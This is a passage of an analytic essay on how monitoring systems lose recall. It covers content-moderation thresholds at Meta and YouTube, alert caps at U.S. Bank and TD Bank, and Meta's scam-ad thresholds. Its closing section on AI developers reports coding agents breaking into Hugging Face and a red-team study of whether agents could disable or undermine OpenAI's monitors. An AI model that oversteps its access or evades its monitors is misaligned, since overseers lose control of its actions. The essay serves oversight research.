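A spokesperson denied to the Daily Dot that the document called for budget cuts. The disagreement may only be about wording, since the strategy note describes cutting review capacity to pay for new initiatives, which could leave the total budget unchanged. Either way, the classifier would lose the same labels. Reducing review to save money while the written rules stay the same comes close to capture, but the reported passages don't show how far the classifiers' own standard moved.

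### Requiring more confidence before removal

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content, saying that its automated systems were making too many mistakes and taking down legitimate speech. According to the plan quoted in Daring Fireball (2025), Meta would focus its filters on illegal and high-severity violations and require "higher confidence" before they acted. For milder violations, Meta would rely more on users to report them.

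Meta did this partly by raising the thresholds of its automated systems. It also looked for systems that made too many mistakes and switched them off while it worked on them, and it gave other classifiers more signals to improve their accuracy. Of these changes, only the added signals could be expected to reduce mistakes without increasing misses.

The table shows the results over time. The prevalence figures are for Facebook. The December 2024 estimate of mistakes covers Meta's removals in general, the next two entries cover only the United States, and the later ones cover Facebook worldwide. Meta's summaries mention only the problem areas where prevalence changed noticeably, so "little change" means bullying wasn't among them.

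| Quarter | Mistaken removals | Bullying and harassment, share of views | Violent and graphic content, share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December) | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | 0.07–0.08% | about 0.09% |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | little change | up, amount not given |
| Q3 2025 | under 10% of removals | up, amount not given | 0.19–0.20% |
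| Q4 2025 | little change, except during a brief bug | little change | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | about 9% of removals | little change | 0.20–0.21% |

The last row comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which compares the second quarter of 2026 directly with the end of 2025.

On the favourable reading, Meta corrected a monitor that was far too strict. If 10–20% of removals were wrong, halving those mistakes spared many people. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many kinds of mistakes, and pointed to reports that some of them involved heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. The prevalence of most kinds of violation also stayed about the same, which suggests that many of the removals Meta stopped making had done little good.

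A platform can make fewer mistakes just by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's total removals in some areas, including bullying and hateful content, fell by as much as half in early 2025. If a platform goes from 100 removals with 15 mistakes to 50 removals with 7.5 mistakes, it halves its mistakes, but its precision is still 85% and it removes half as many real violations. Meta's figures don't fit this example exactly, because the halving of mistakes applied to the United States and the fall in removals varied by type of content. Its later precision figures suggest a real improvement on December 2024, though a higher threshold for removal could also produce that.

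The prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Someone who sees 1,000 posts a week would have gone from seeing about one such post every week and a half to about two a week. At least some of the increase came from the new policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the changes made to reduce mistakes, and mentions extra measures to limit it. This is strong evidence that reducing mistakes did let through more violent content, since Meta had little reason to blame its own policy if it hadn't.

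Meta explains the rest of the increase differently. It attributed the rise in early 2025 to more sharing of violent content as well as its work to reduce enforcement mistakes, and the rise in 2026 to real-world events. The third quarter of 2025 is the hardest to interpret. Violent content reached 0.19–0.20% and bullying also rose, but Meta attributed these increases largely to the same kind of change in reviewer training that later affected the Instagram figures. If the new labels were more accurate, the old ones had been missing violations, so the true level in 2024 was higher than 0.06–0.07% and the real increase was less than threefold. The published figures don't show how much less.

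Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which better training for labellers raised the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook. Meta could separate the effect of the training from any real change in violent content by having the newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample, much as the Duke researchers used an unchanged idea to detect shifts in their raters' standards.

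The bullying figures have a further weakness. According to the bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the metric counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. It would leave out a cruel joke that only the victim's classmates would understand. Classifiers are likely to miss such posts too, so this kind of bullying could increase a lot without affecting the published prevalence.

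Meta also writes the rules, trains the reviewers who label the samples, and calculates the mistakes and the prevalence. If its reviewers became more lenient, the same removals would look less accurate, but the posts left up would appear to contain fewer violations. Loosening the written rules has a similar effect, because content that the rules allow no longer counts towards prevalence. Rosen promised an independent audit by the accounting firm EY in 2021, but an audit that only checks whether Meta followed its own procedure wouldn't reveal a shift in the reviewers' standard. To detect that shift, outside reviewers would have to label some of the posts themselves.

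Meta chose to make the January change and announced it, so it was not drift. It is harder to tell whether it was recalibration or capture. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that looser moderation saves platforms money and keeps more content online for users to engage with. Those benefits are real, but they would exist even if the old thresholds had been much too strict, so they don't show that the change was capture.

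### YouTube's public-interest exception

In December 2024, YouTube loosened its standard without announcing it, telling moderators to leave up more rule-breaking videos if they were in the public interest. The New York Times revealed the change six months later, in an article that also appeared in The Star as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025). The limit on how much of such a video could break the rules rose from a quarter to half, or from 45 minutes to 90 in a three-hour podcast.

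The category covers discussions of elections, race, gender, immigration, censorship and other contested subjects. The training material told moderators to avoid restricting a video when the value of free expression "may outweigh harm risk". If they had doubts, they were supposed to ask their superiors rather than remove the video.

The company illustrated the policy with real cases. One video falsely claimed that Covid vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube kept it because it covered current news and the creator hadn't explicitly advised against vaccination. A 43-minute video about the hearings for Donald Trump's cabinet nominees stayed up despite a slur against a transgender person, because that was its only violation. In a South Korean video, a commentator imagined the country's former president in a guillotine. YouTube considered the risk low, partly because such an execution wasn't feasible.

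A YouTube spokesperson told the Times that the company regularly updates its guidance as public discussion changes, and that its goal is still to protect free expression while preventing serious harm. YouTube also said that the exceptions apply to only a small portion of content, according to Mezha. YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. People may have uploaded more such videos, so the increase doesn't show that enforcement got stricter. By December 2025, YouTube had expanded its public rules to explain the exception (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

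The Times article doesn't describe how YouTube trains its classifiers, but using these decisions as labels would be risky. In each of the three cases, YouTube recognised that the video broke a rule but kept it. If its records contain only the word "kept", the vaccine video has the same label as a harmless cooking video. A classifier trained on those labels could learn that false claims about vaccines are acceptable, and then pass them in videos that have no public interest.

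A classifier might also learn the crude shortcut of being lenient whenever a video mentions politicians or other well-known people, because the training material counted such mentions as a sign that the vaccine video was newsworthy. Older labels would also conflict with newer ones. If a third of a political video breaks the rules, moderators would have removed it in November 2024 but kept it in January 2025.

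Moderators can fix this with little extra work by recording whether a video breaks a rule separately from what they decide to do about it. The classifier can then learn each from its own label. AI developers need the same distinction when a reviewer closes a flag because the violation did no harm.

### Replacing moderators with AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would move to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors for moderation. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Financial Times reported that language models already handled about half of the requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle about 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too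 fast* dates the first half of this shift to 2025. The Financial Times's sources expected the shift to save billions of dollars, but Meta denied that cost was the reason and said the models were better.

In Meta's early results, one system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The average gain is smaller. In a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If people got 10 removals in 100 wrong, the systems would get 8.7 wrong. This is still an improvement on both measures, which a change of threshold alone can't achieve.

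Meta employees gave the Guardian a much worse account in November 2026. They described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said that the AI often removed legitimate posts because it missed nuances, especially in languages other than English. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month, but such counts also depend on how many people know about the group, and some of the accounts may have broken the rules.

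The employees' complaints and Meta's averages could both be accurate, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall but more in languages or political disputes where few people remain to correct it.

With fewer contractors, other people have to make the corrections. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) assigns the work to the company's own experts, who write the policies, train the models and check their performance. Meta compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. People also make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. Users still supply some corrections by reporting posts and appealing against removals.

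A small group of experts may well produce better labels than thousands of hurried contractors. But they can't label nearly as many posts, and if they all misread a rule, fewer people can disagree with them. The contractors' past labels also remain in the training data, with any habits they reflect, and will become less useful as slang and scams change.

Since early 2025, Meta has also used language models to remove posts from the human review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule. This saves reviewers a lot of pointless work, but it hides from them the violations that the models most confidently miss.

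In March 2026, Meta said it would also use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If the measuring model misses the same kinds of violations as the model that removes posts, those violations could stay up and go uncounted, making prevalence look lower than it is. Meta could test for this by having people label part of the same sample without seeing the AI's answers, then publishing how often the people and the AI disagreed.

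## Court documents and leaked files on loosened monitoring

Court papers and leaked files sometimes show who asked to change a threshold and why, because they draw on the memos, emails and meeting minutes of the people involved. The fullest accounts concern two American banks, U.S. Bank and TD Bank, and Meta's handling of advertisers it suspected of fraud.

These cases became public because something had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often organisations loosen their monitors. They also involve simpler retuning than the simulations do. Managers set caps, thresholds and budgets, and none of the records describe a model being retrained on reviewers' corrections. But the records contain evidence of motive, which helps distinguish capture from drift.

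### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

American banks must watch transactions for signs of money laundering and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. In 2018, U.S. Bank's parent company settled criminal charges over its failure to do this properly. The company agreed that the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* was accurate.

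The bank began using a commercial monitor called SearchSpace in 2004. One part, the Security Blanket, scored every transaction each month for how unusual it was for that customer. The other part was a set of rules, called queries, that looked for particular signs of laundering. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, rather than an alert for every transaction above a chosen score. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing.

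Staff had a respectable reason for the cut. They wanted more time for the queries, which were better at finding suspicious activity. But the bank had only 22 queries, and it also capped the six that produced the most alerts. The meeting minutes contain no reason for those caps. Notes from as early as 2005 show that the limits increasingly depended on staffing. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and 32 in 2012, when it had more than $340 billion in assets.

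A cap on alerts has the same effect as raising the threshold when the number of runs grows. Suppose the AI developer in the running example limits its monitor to 2,088 flags a day, the number it raises at the original threshold. If the agents' work then doubles to 200,000 runs a day, the monitor would raise 4,176 flags without the cap, so the cap discards the lower-scoring half. That leaves 1,044 flags per 100,000 runs, which is between the original threshold's 2,088 and the higher threshold's 270. Recall therefore falls to between 90% and 70%, even though nobody has changed a setting and the reviewers have as much work as before.

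FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes two other ways the bank lost alerts. An account that had produced an alert couldn't produce another for 90 days, however suspicious its new activity and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. This suppression rule probably saved investigators from looking at the same customer twice, but when the bank reviewed just three queries in 2013, it concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. Staff also left other alerts unread. In June 2013, the monitor flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, though some may have been counted twice, and staff reviewed fewer than 100.

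### How the bank stopped measuring its misses

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank had a good way to check whether its caps were making it miss suspicious activity. In what the bank called below-threshold testing, investigators regularly took a small sample of alerts that had fallen just short of the threshold and investigated them as if they had passed it. If many of these alerts led to suspicious activity reports, the threshold was probably too high.

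The table compares these tests with two later checks.

| Check | Items examined | Share found suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Tests up to October 2009 | 47 alerts just below the threshold | 36% |
| Tests in the year to November 2011 | samples from four queries | 50% on average |
| Outside consultant, 2014 | 68 accounts below the 2013 limits | 38% |
| Reanalysis after the settlement with the bank's regulator | 24,179 new alerts | 9% |

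The bank's anti-money-laundering officer put the 2009 rate at 26%, but 17 reports from 47 alerts is 36%. In 2011, the rates for the four queries ranged from 30% to 80%.

In the running example, only one in 91 of the flags that the higher threshold removed was a real violation, whereas about half of the alerts sampled in U.S. Bank's 2011 tests led to a report.

The tests sampled the alerts closest to the threshold, where suspicious activity is most common, so these rates don't apply to everything the caps removed. The reanalysis covered much more, including money transfers that the bank hadn't monitored, and its rate was far lower. A report also records only the bank's suspicion, which may be wrong. Still, even 9% is more than twice the precision of the developer's original queue.

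In December 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer sent the chief compliance officer a memo with the test results. The memo described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and warned that a regulator could use the results to argue for reviewing more alerts. The anti-money-laundering officer asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer, and wrote again in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

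Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough people to investigate the extra alerts. Instead, it stopped the tests in about April 2012. According to the minutes, most of the customers the tests identified would eventually cross the threshold anyway, and investigators would look at them then. The employee who came up with this argument admitted that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half the customers had crossed. It also ignored how long they might take. The real reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity the bank didn't have the staff to pursue. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's regulator could ask to read them.

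The bank also avoided an independent review, which might have exposed the problem. In 2008, its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), criticised the bank for not properly validating SearchSpace. In 2010, the OCC found that the person who had since validated the system was also responsible for it. The manager of SearchSpace kept writing the validations and asked a colleague to sign them, with the assurance that the colleague was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The manager expected a proper outside review to cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

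A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the cap on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013, staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, and the monthly total then stayed between 380 and 610. An auditor who checked only the new settings would have found ordinary thresholds and no cap. The problem was how staff had chosen the thresholds, and to find it an auditor would also have needed an honest record of the reasons for each change.

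The chief compliance officer falsely told the new managers that the OCC already knew about the caps, and deleted references to them from a presentation for the chief executive. The practice became known in 2014, after a new OCC examiner who had once worked at the bank began asking about it.

The bank later reanalysed several six-month periods and, because of the suppressed alerts alone, filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of transactions. The full number of missed reports must be higher, since the caps lasted at least five years. The parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and FinCEN's agreement cost the bank another $70 million, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN also fined the former chief operational risk officer $450,000. By the settlement, the bank had 228 people whose work included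 investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

The vendor's original advice may have been innocent, and moving staff from the Security Blanket to the queries was reasonable. The case became capture when managers learned what the monitoring missed because of the caps and kept the caps to avoid hiring people.

### New York's attempt to ban tuning by headcount

FinCEN had already told banks that it considered capping alerts based on staffing levels reckless. In December 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services proposed a rule that would have explicitly forbidden banks to change their transaction monitoring programmes because they lacked the resources to review the alerts or wanted to file fewer suspicious activity reports.

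The department dropped that ban from the final rule, known as Part 504, which it adopted in June 2016. The rule still requires banks to test their monitoring, fund it, and keep checking that their rules and thresholds make sense. If a bank finds that something needs major improvement, it must document the problem and its plan for fixing it, and make those documents available to the regulator. The board or a senior officer must also confirm compliance every year. The rule applies to institutions that New York charters or licenses, so it wouldn't have covered U.S. Bank, which has a national charter.

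The ban would have been hard to enforce. Reducing false positives saves reviewers' time even when done for good reasons, so the regulator would have had to prove which motive came first. U.S. Bank's minutes show how easily staff can write down a different motive. A duty to test thresholds avoids this problem, because a test can show that a threshold is too high whatever the bank's reason for setting it. But the duty works only if the bank can't quietly cancel the tests, as U.S. Bank did.

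### TD Bank and the monitor that stayed the same

A monitor can also lose recall because it stays the same while people's behaviour changes. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, file inaccurate reports on cash transactions, and launder money. Its settlement with the Justice Department was $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty, and the OCC (2024) imposed a $450 million penalty.

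The charging document, the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), describes what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which senior executives expected every department's budget to stay level from year to year. The bank spent less on anti-money-laundering work in the United States in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26% in that time. Two of the executives in charge listed keeping to the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments.

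TD's monitor used about 40 rules, called scenarios. Prosecutors say the bank added no scenarios and made no substantive changes to existing ones from at least 2014 until late 2022. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) mentions a dozen additions between 2013 and 2015, so this period may have begun slightly later. TD admitted the facts in its guilty pleas but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

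From about 2011, the monitor's scenarios did not cover domestic electronic transfers, most cheques, or transfers between TD accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, these exclusions left 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, a total of $18.3 trillion, unmonitored. Many of these would have been wages and household bills, so 92% is not the share of money laundering that the bank missed. Lowering a monitor's thresholds cannot catch violations in transactions it never checks.

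TD's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows that a monitor can cover an activity in name only. The bank launched Zelle for its customers in April 2017 but didn't run the payments through its monitor until 2020. It then added them to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which raised an alert when a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Zelle customers could move only $10,000 in any 30 days, so they would have had to use almost all of that allowance in five days to set off an alert. It was technically true when the bank's executives told the OCC in 2021 that it was monitoring Zelle with scenarios.

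New products like this can lower recall without any change to the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations in the activity it was built for and none in a new payment service. If 40% of violations move to the new service, overall recall falls from 90% to 54%. A developer would have the same problem if it gave its agents a new tool but left the tool's actions out of the monitor's input.

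TD did make some changes to its scenarios. It removed at least nine of them, and almost all its other changes reduced the number of alerts. In about 2011, it switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions, intending to adjust them and switch them back on. They stayed off until late 2022. During that time, two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that raised no alerts.

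The list of high-risk countries had a similar history. Managers approved changes to it only if false positives would stay the same or fall, so staff could remove countries but not add them. According to FinCEN, including every high-risk country would have increased alerts from the cash-machine scenarios by more than 250%. Managers had a real workload problem, but they dealt with it by leaving known risks unmonitored. As with the exceptions in SigmaHQ's rules, loosening the monitor was easy and few people went back to tighten it.

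TD had also largely stopped testing below its thresholds by the start of 2018. After the U.S. Bank settlement that February, a senior TD executive assured an oversight committee that, unlike U.S. Bank, TD did "a lot of analysis and work below each threshold". TD's executives knew what U.S. Bank had done wrong, but from 2018 to 2022 TD tested the thresholds of only one scenario.

FinCEN attributes TD's delays in changing its monitoring scenarios mainly to underinvestment. It quotes managers who in late 2021 described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required. TD's managers blamed old technology, with some justification. The bank paused changes to the scenarios while it upgraded its monitor from late 2016 to December 2019, and again while it planned a replacement. Pausing changes is a normal precaution for a few months, but these pauses lasted for years.

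Much of this started as drift, since nobody seems to have intended to let criminals use Zelle unmonitored. It became capture when employees pointed out the gaps and managers refused to close them because of the cost. Employees proposed monitoring domestic transfers as early as 2012, and others asked again in 2019 and 2020.

The size of the gap became clear in 2023, when the bank compared the old monitor with its replacement. Over a five-and-a-half-month test, the new system covered about $1 trillion more in wire transfers, and the bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts. According to FinCEN, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference between August 2023 and February 2024 but didn't add other controls or tell regulators. Running a second monitor on the same activity is a good way to find blind spots if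 the people who see the results are willing to pay for the extra review.

### Meta's threshold for banning suspected scammers

The two banks saved money by reviewing fewer alerts. Meta had another reason to be lenient, because the advertisers its monitor suspected were paying customers. Reuters reported on Meta's internal files in November and December 2025, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents in the first article gave a selective and distorted view of the company's approach. Reuters hasn't had to prove its account in court, and Meta, unlike the banks, has admitted no wrongdoing.

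According to the files, Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. If those estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are fraudsters, and all 100 can keep advertising. The files also indicate that Meta's warning systems had already flagged much of the fraud. Better detection would therefore help only if it raised the estimates for more fraudsters to at least 95%.

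Some simple mathematics shows what a 95% threshold implies. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *H* the harm done by leaving a fraudster in place, and *C* the cost of banning an honest advertiser. A ban is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At the threshold, the two sides are equal, so *C*/*H* = 0.95/0.05 = 19. Meta would be treating one mistaken ban as 19 times as bad as leaving one fraudster on the platform. That might be reasonable if the mistaken ban hit a small shop that depends on Facebook for its customers and the typical fraudster did little harm. It is much harder to justify for large fraudsters. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month in advertising revenue.

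The calculation leaves out a third option, which Meta introduced in 2024. Advertisers who look like scammers but score below the threshold have to bid more to win an advertising slot, a practice known in Meta's files as "penalty bids". Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one. Stone said that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, Meta didn't introduce the penalty simply to make more money from fraud. But people still see the scam ads that win at the higher price, and those ads do just as much harm.

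Meta was also more lenient with its bigger customers. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and kept running. Reuters' article includes no specific reply from Meta on these numbers. A big fraudster reaches more victims, so the higher cost of mistakenly banning a big advertiser doesn't by itself justify such a large difference.

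The clearest financial limit is in a February 2025 document. In the first half of that year, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. According to a separate document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. If the limit was strict, the team could have given up only about 4% of that income, even if it blocked no honest advertisers. It could probably have blocked somewhat more than that, because other advertisers would have bought some of the empty slots.

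Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge told staff to be cautious because "we have specific revenue guardrails", so at least one manager treated it as a constraint. Reuters doesn't report whether the team ever reached it.

Even a soft limit like this is a poor way to run a monitor, because it isn't tied to accuracy. If fraud doubles, the same allowance covers half as large a share of it. The allowance also had to cover honest ads that the team blocked by mistake, which gave staff a good reason to avoid false positives but also a reason to leave doubtful advertisers alone. Meta made a similar trade-off in 2025 when it required more confidence before removing ordinary posts, but it announced that change.

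### The rise and fall of enforcement in China

Meta's files include something close to a before-and-after test of stricter enforcement. Chinese companies can't reach Chinese users through Facebook, but they spent more than $18 billion in 2024 advertising to people abroad. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

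Late that year, the team was "asked to pause" after what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg). Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025, banned ads were back to about 16% of Meta's revenue from China.

Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its closure but had told teams to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone also said that Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, and that Meta restored the freeze on new agencies in late 2024 because so many of them misbehaved. Users' reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months, Stone said in Lazarus (2025), *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud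 epidemic*.

The fall to 9% is strong evidence that Meta had not been doing all it could. The later rise is weaker evidence, since scammers may have found new methods. All three percentages are Meta's own estimates. The number of blocked ads means little without the number that got through. The drop in user reports is encouraging, but users may also have given up on reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

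The files contain better evidence about motive. In February 2025, managers decided to stop trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from other countries, and instead to keep the share of global harm that came from China steady. Stone said this was part of a decision to focus on the worst harms worldwide. That May, staff found 800 accounts that had brought in $28 million in a month from ads that broke the rules. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them, a colleague replied "the revenue impact is too high". Meta told Reuters the figures in the document weren't final and it had later removed many dozens of accounts.

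Human review made things worse in this case. When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of its top Chinese agencies, the ad stayed up until a person had checked it. The check was meant to prevent mistakes, but when reviewers were busy it could take days or never happen. Meta acknowledged in an internal document that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences. An AI developer that lets a flagged agent keep working until a reviewer is free could have the same problem, and cutting review staff would make it worse.

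### Cleaning up the regulators' test

Whereas U.S. Bank stopped a test that was producing bad results, Meta found a way to get better results from a test that regulators were running. Japanese regulators had been searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of its ads, to see how well the company was dealing with scams. According to a Reuters article that Carrier Management republished, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Before long they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and a prominent Japanese politician praised the improvement. Meta later used the tactic in other countries.

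Stone said this wasn't misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, since deleting a scam ad stopped anyone else from seeing it. A consumer group alleges in a lawsuit that other users' results stayed the same (PPC Land describes the complaint), but this doesn't match Reuters' account. But the searches had been useful as a rough sample of all the ads on the platform, and after the clean-up they mainly showed how thoroughly Meta had searched for those particular words. Staff had written that they wanted to make problematic ads "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists.

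A reference set can lose its value in the same way if a team knows which items its examiners will use and retunes the monitor until it catches those items. The monitor's score can then rise much faster than its recall on everything else.

### Lawsuits over the scam ads

The leaked files have led to several lawsuits. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and Meta said it strongly disagreed with the allegations. Santa Clara County, California, sued in May 2026, accusing the company of limiting its anti-scam work to protect revenue (Quartz, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over these allegations (Washenko (2026), *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). The state alleges that Meta helped create scam ads and profited from them (Stanciuc (2026), *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

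Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) notes that the Santa Clara complaint cites documents Reuters had already reported on. The complaint therefore doesn't independently confirm the original claims, and the growing number of lawsuits doesn't make them more certain.

Meta has also won cases about fraudulent ads. In June 2026, a federal judge threw out a lawsuit over ads that fraudsters had placed on Facebook (MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026)). Another dismissed investors' claims that Meta's AI tools had enabled investment scams (Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). The investors lost because federal securities law barred their state claims, so that ruling didn't settle whether a company may knowingly keep running ads that its own monitor has flagged as likely scams. Santa Clara County's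 case raises that question directly. The county's central allegation is that Meta's systems flagged likely scams and the company charged the scammers more instead of stopping them (BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026)).

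## What AI developers disclose about their own monitors

Most public information about AI developers' monitors comes from posts the developers chose to publish, along with a few tests by other researchers. By contrast, managers at U.S. Bank, TD Bank and Meta didn't expect outsiders to read what they wrote about their thresholds. The developers' posts explain how the monitors work in more detail than they explain how a reviewer's decision changes them.

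### OpenAI's layers

In March 2026, OpenAI's main monitor for its coding agents was GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read the full record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. A person reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes, and older models read the same sessions as a further check. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as others they had not. This is weak evidence of high recall, because employees mostly notice the obvious cases.

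OpenAI expanded its monitoring system after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The system now has four automated layers. Probes of a model's internal activity pass anything suspicious to a model-based reviewer. An investigative agent and then an automated investigation follow, each more thorough and more expensive than the layer before it, before people respond. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

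If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. In most review queues, the activity continues while a case is undecided, so this rule removes one reason to dismiss flags too easily. But a false flag can halt a training run, which gives the researchers who lose time a good reason to ask for fewer flags.

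A violation normally reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. Suppose each of the four layers passes on 95% of the violations it sees, and the layers' mistakes are unrelated. People would then see about 81% of all violations (0.95⁴). If engineers loosened every layer so that it passed on only 90%, people would see about 66%. The loss would be smaller if the layers tended to miss the same violations.

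OpenAI partly guards against this by also passing a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer. In the running example, the original monitor leaves about 97,900 runs unflagged each day, 10 of them violations. A 5% sample would contain about 4,900 runs and, on average, one violation every two days. If the next layer caught 80% of these, it would find about 12 a month. If the first layer got worse and missed 30 violations a day, the next layer would find about 36 a month, an increase that chance would be unlikely to explain. People would need about 400 hours a day to read the same sample.

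But a model reads the sample, so this differs from a random audit by people. If both layers have learned to accept deleted tests, for example, the second will pass the same runs as the first. Loosening both layers together could even make the first look better, since the second would find fewer of its misses.

OpenAI's outline of how it evaluates and improves the system lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitor. The audits could find kinds of violation that nobody has recorded. The outline doesn't list retraining on reviewers' decisions, but engineers could still respond to a week of false alarms by editing the model-based reviewer's prompt or raising a probe's threshold. The outline doesn't specify who would approve such a change or whether anyone would check what else it let through.

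### Activity that no monitor read

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the system as it stood on 21 July. Rein, of METR, and Kaufman, of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or undermine the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier monitoring didn't cover every training run in which models used tools. The 99.9% figure from March is consistent with this because it applied only to coding traffic. The company now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

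The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a longer gap that Anthropic found in its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there were no flags to review and no record that any were missing.

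Nobody seems to have decided that contractors should go unchecked. The classifiers worked as before, so testing them on a reference set would not have revealed the problem. As with TD Bank's unmonitored transfers, the problem was which data the monitor received, so changing thresholds or retraining could not have fixed it.

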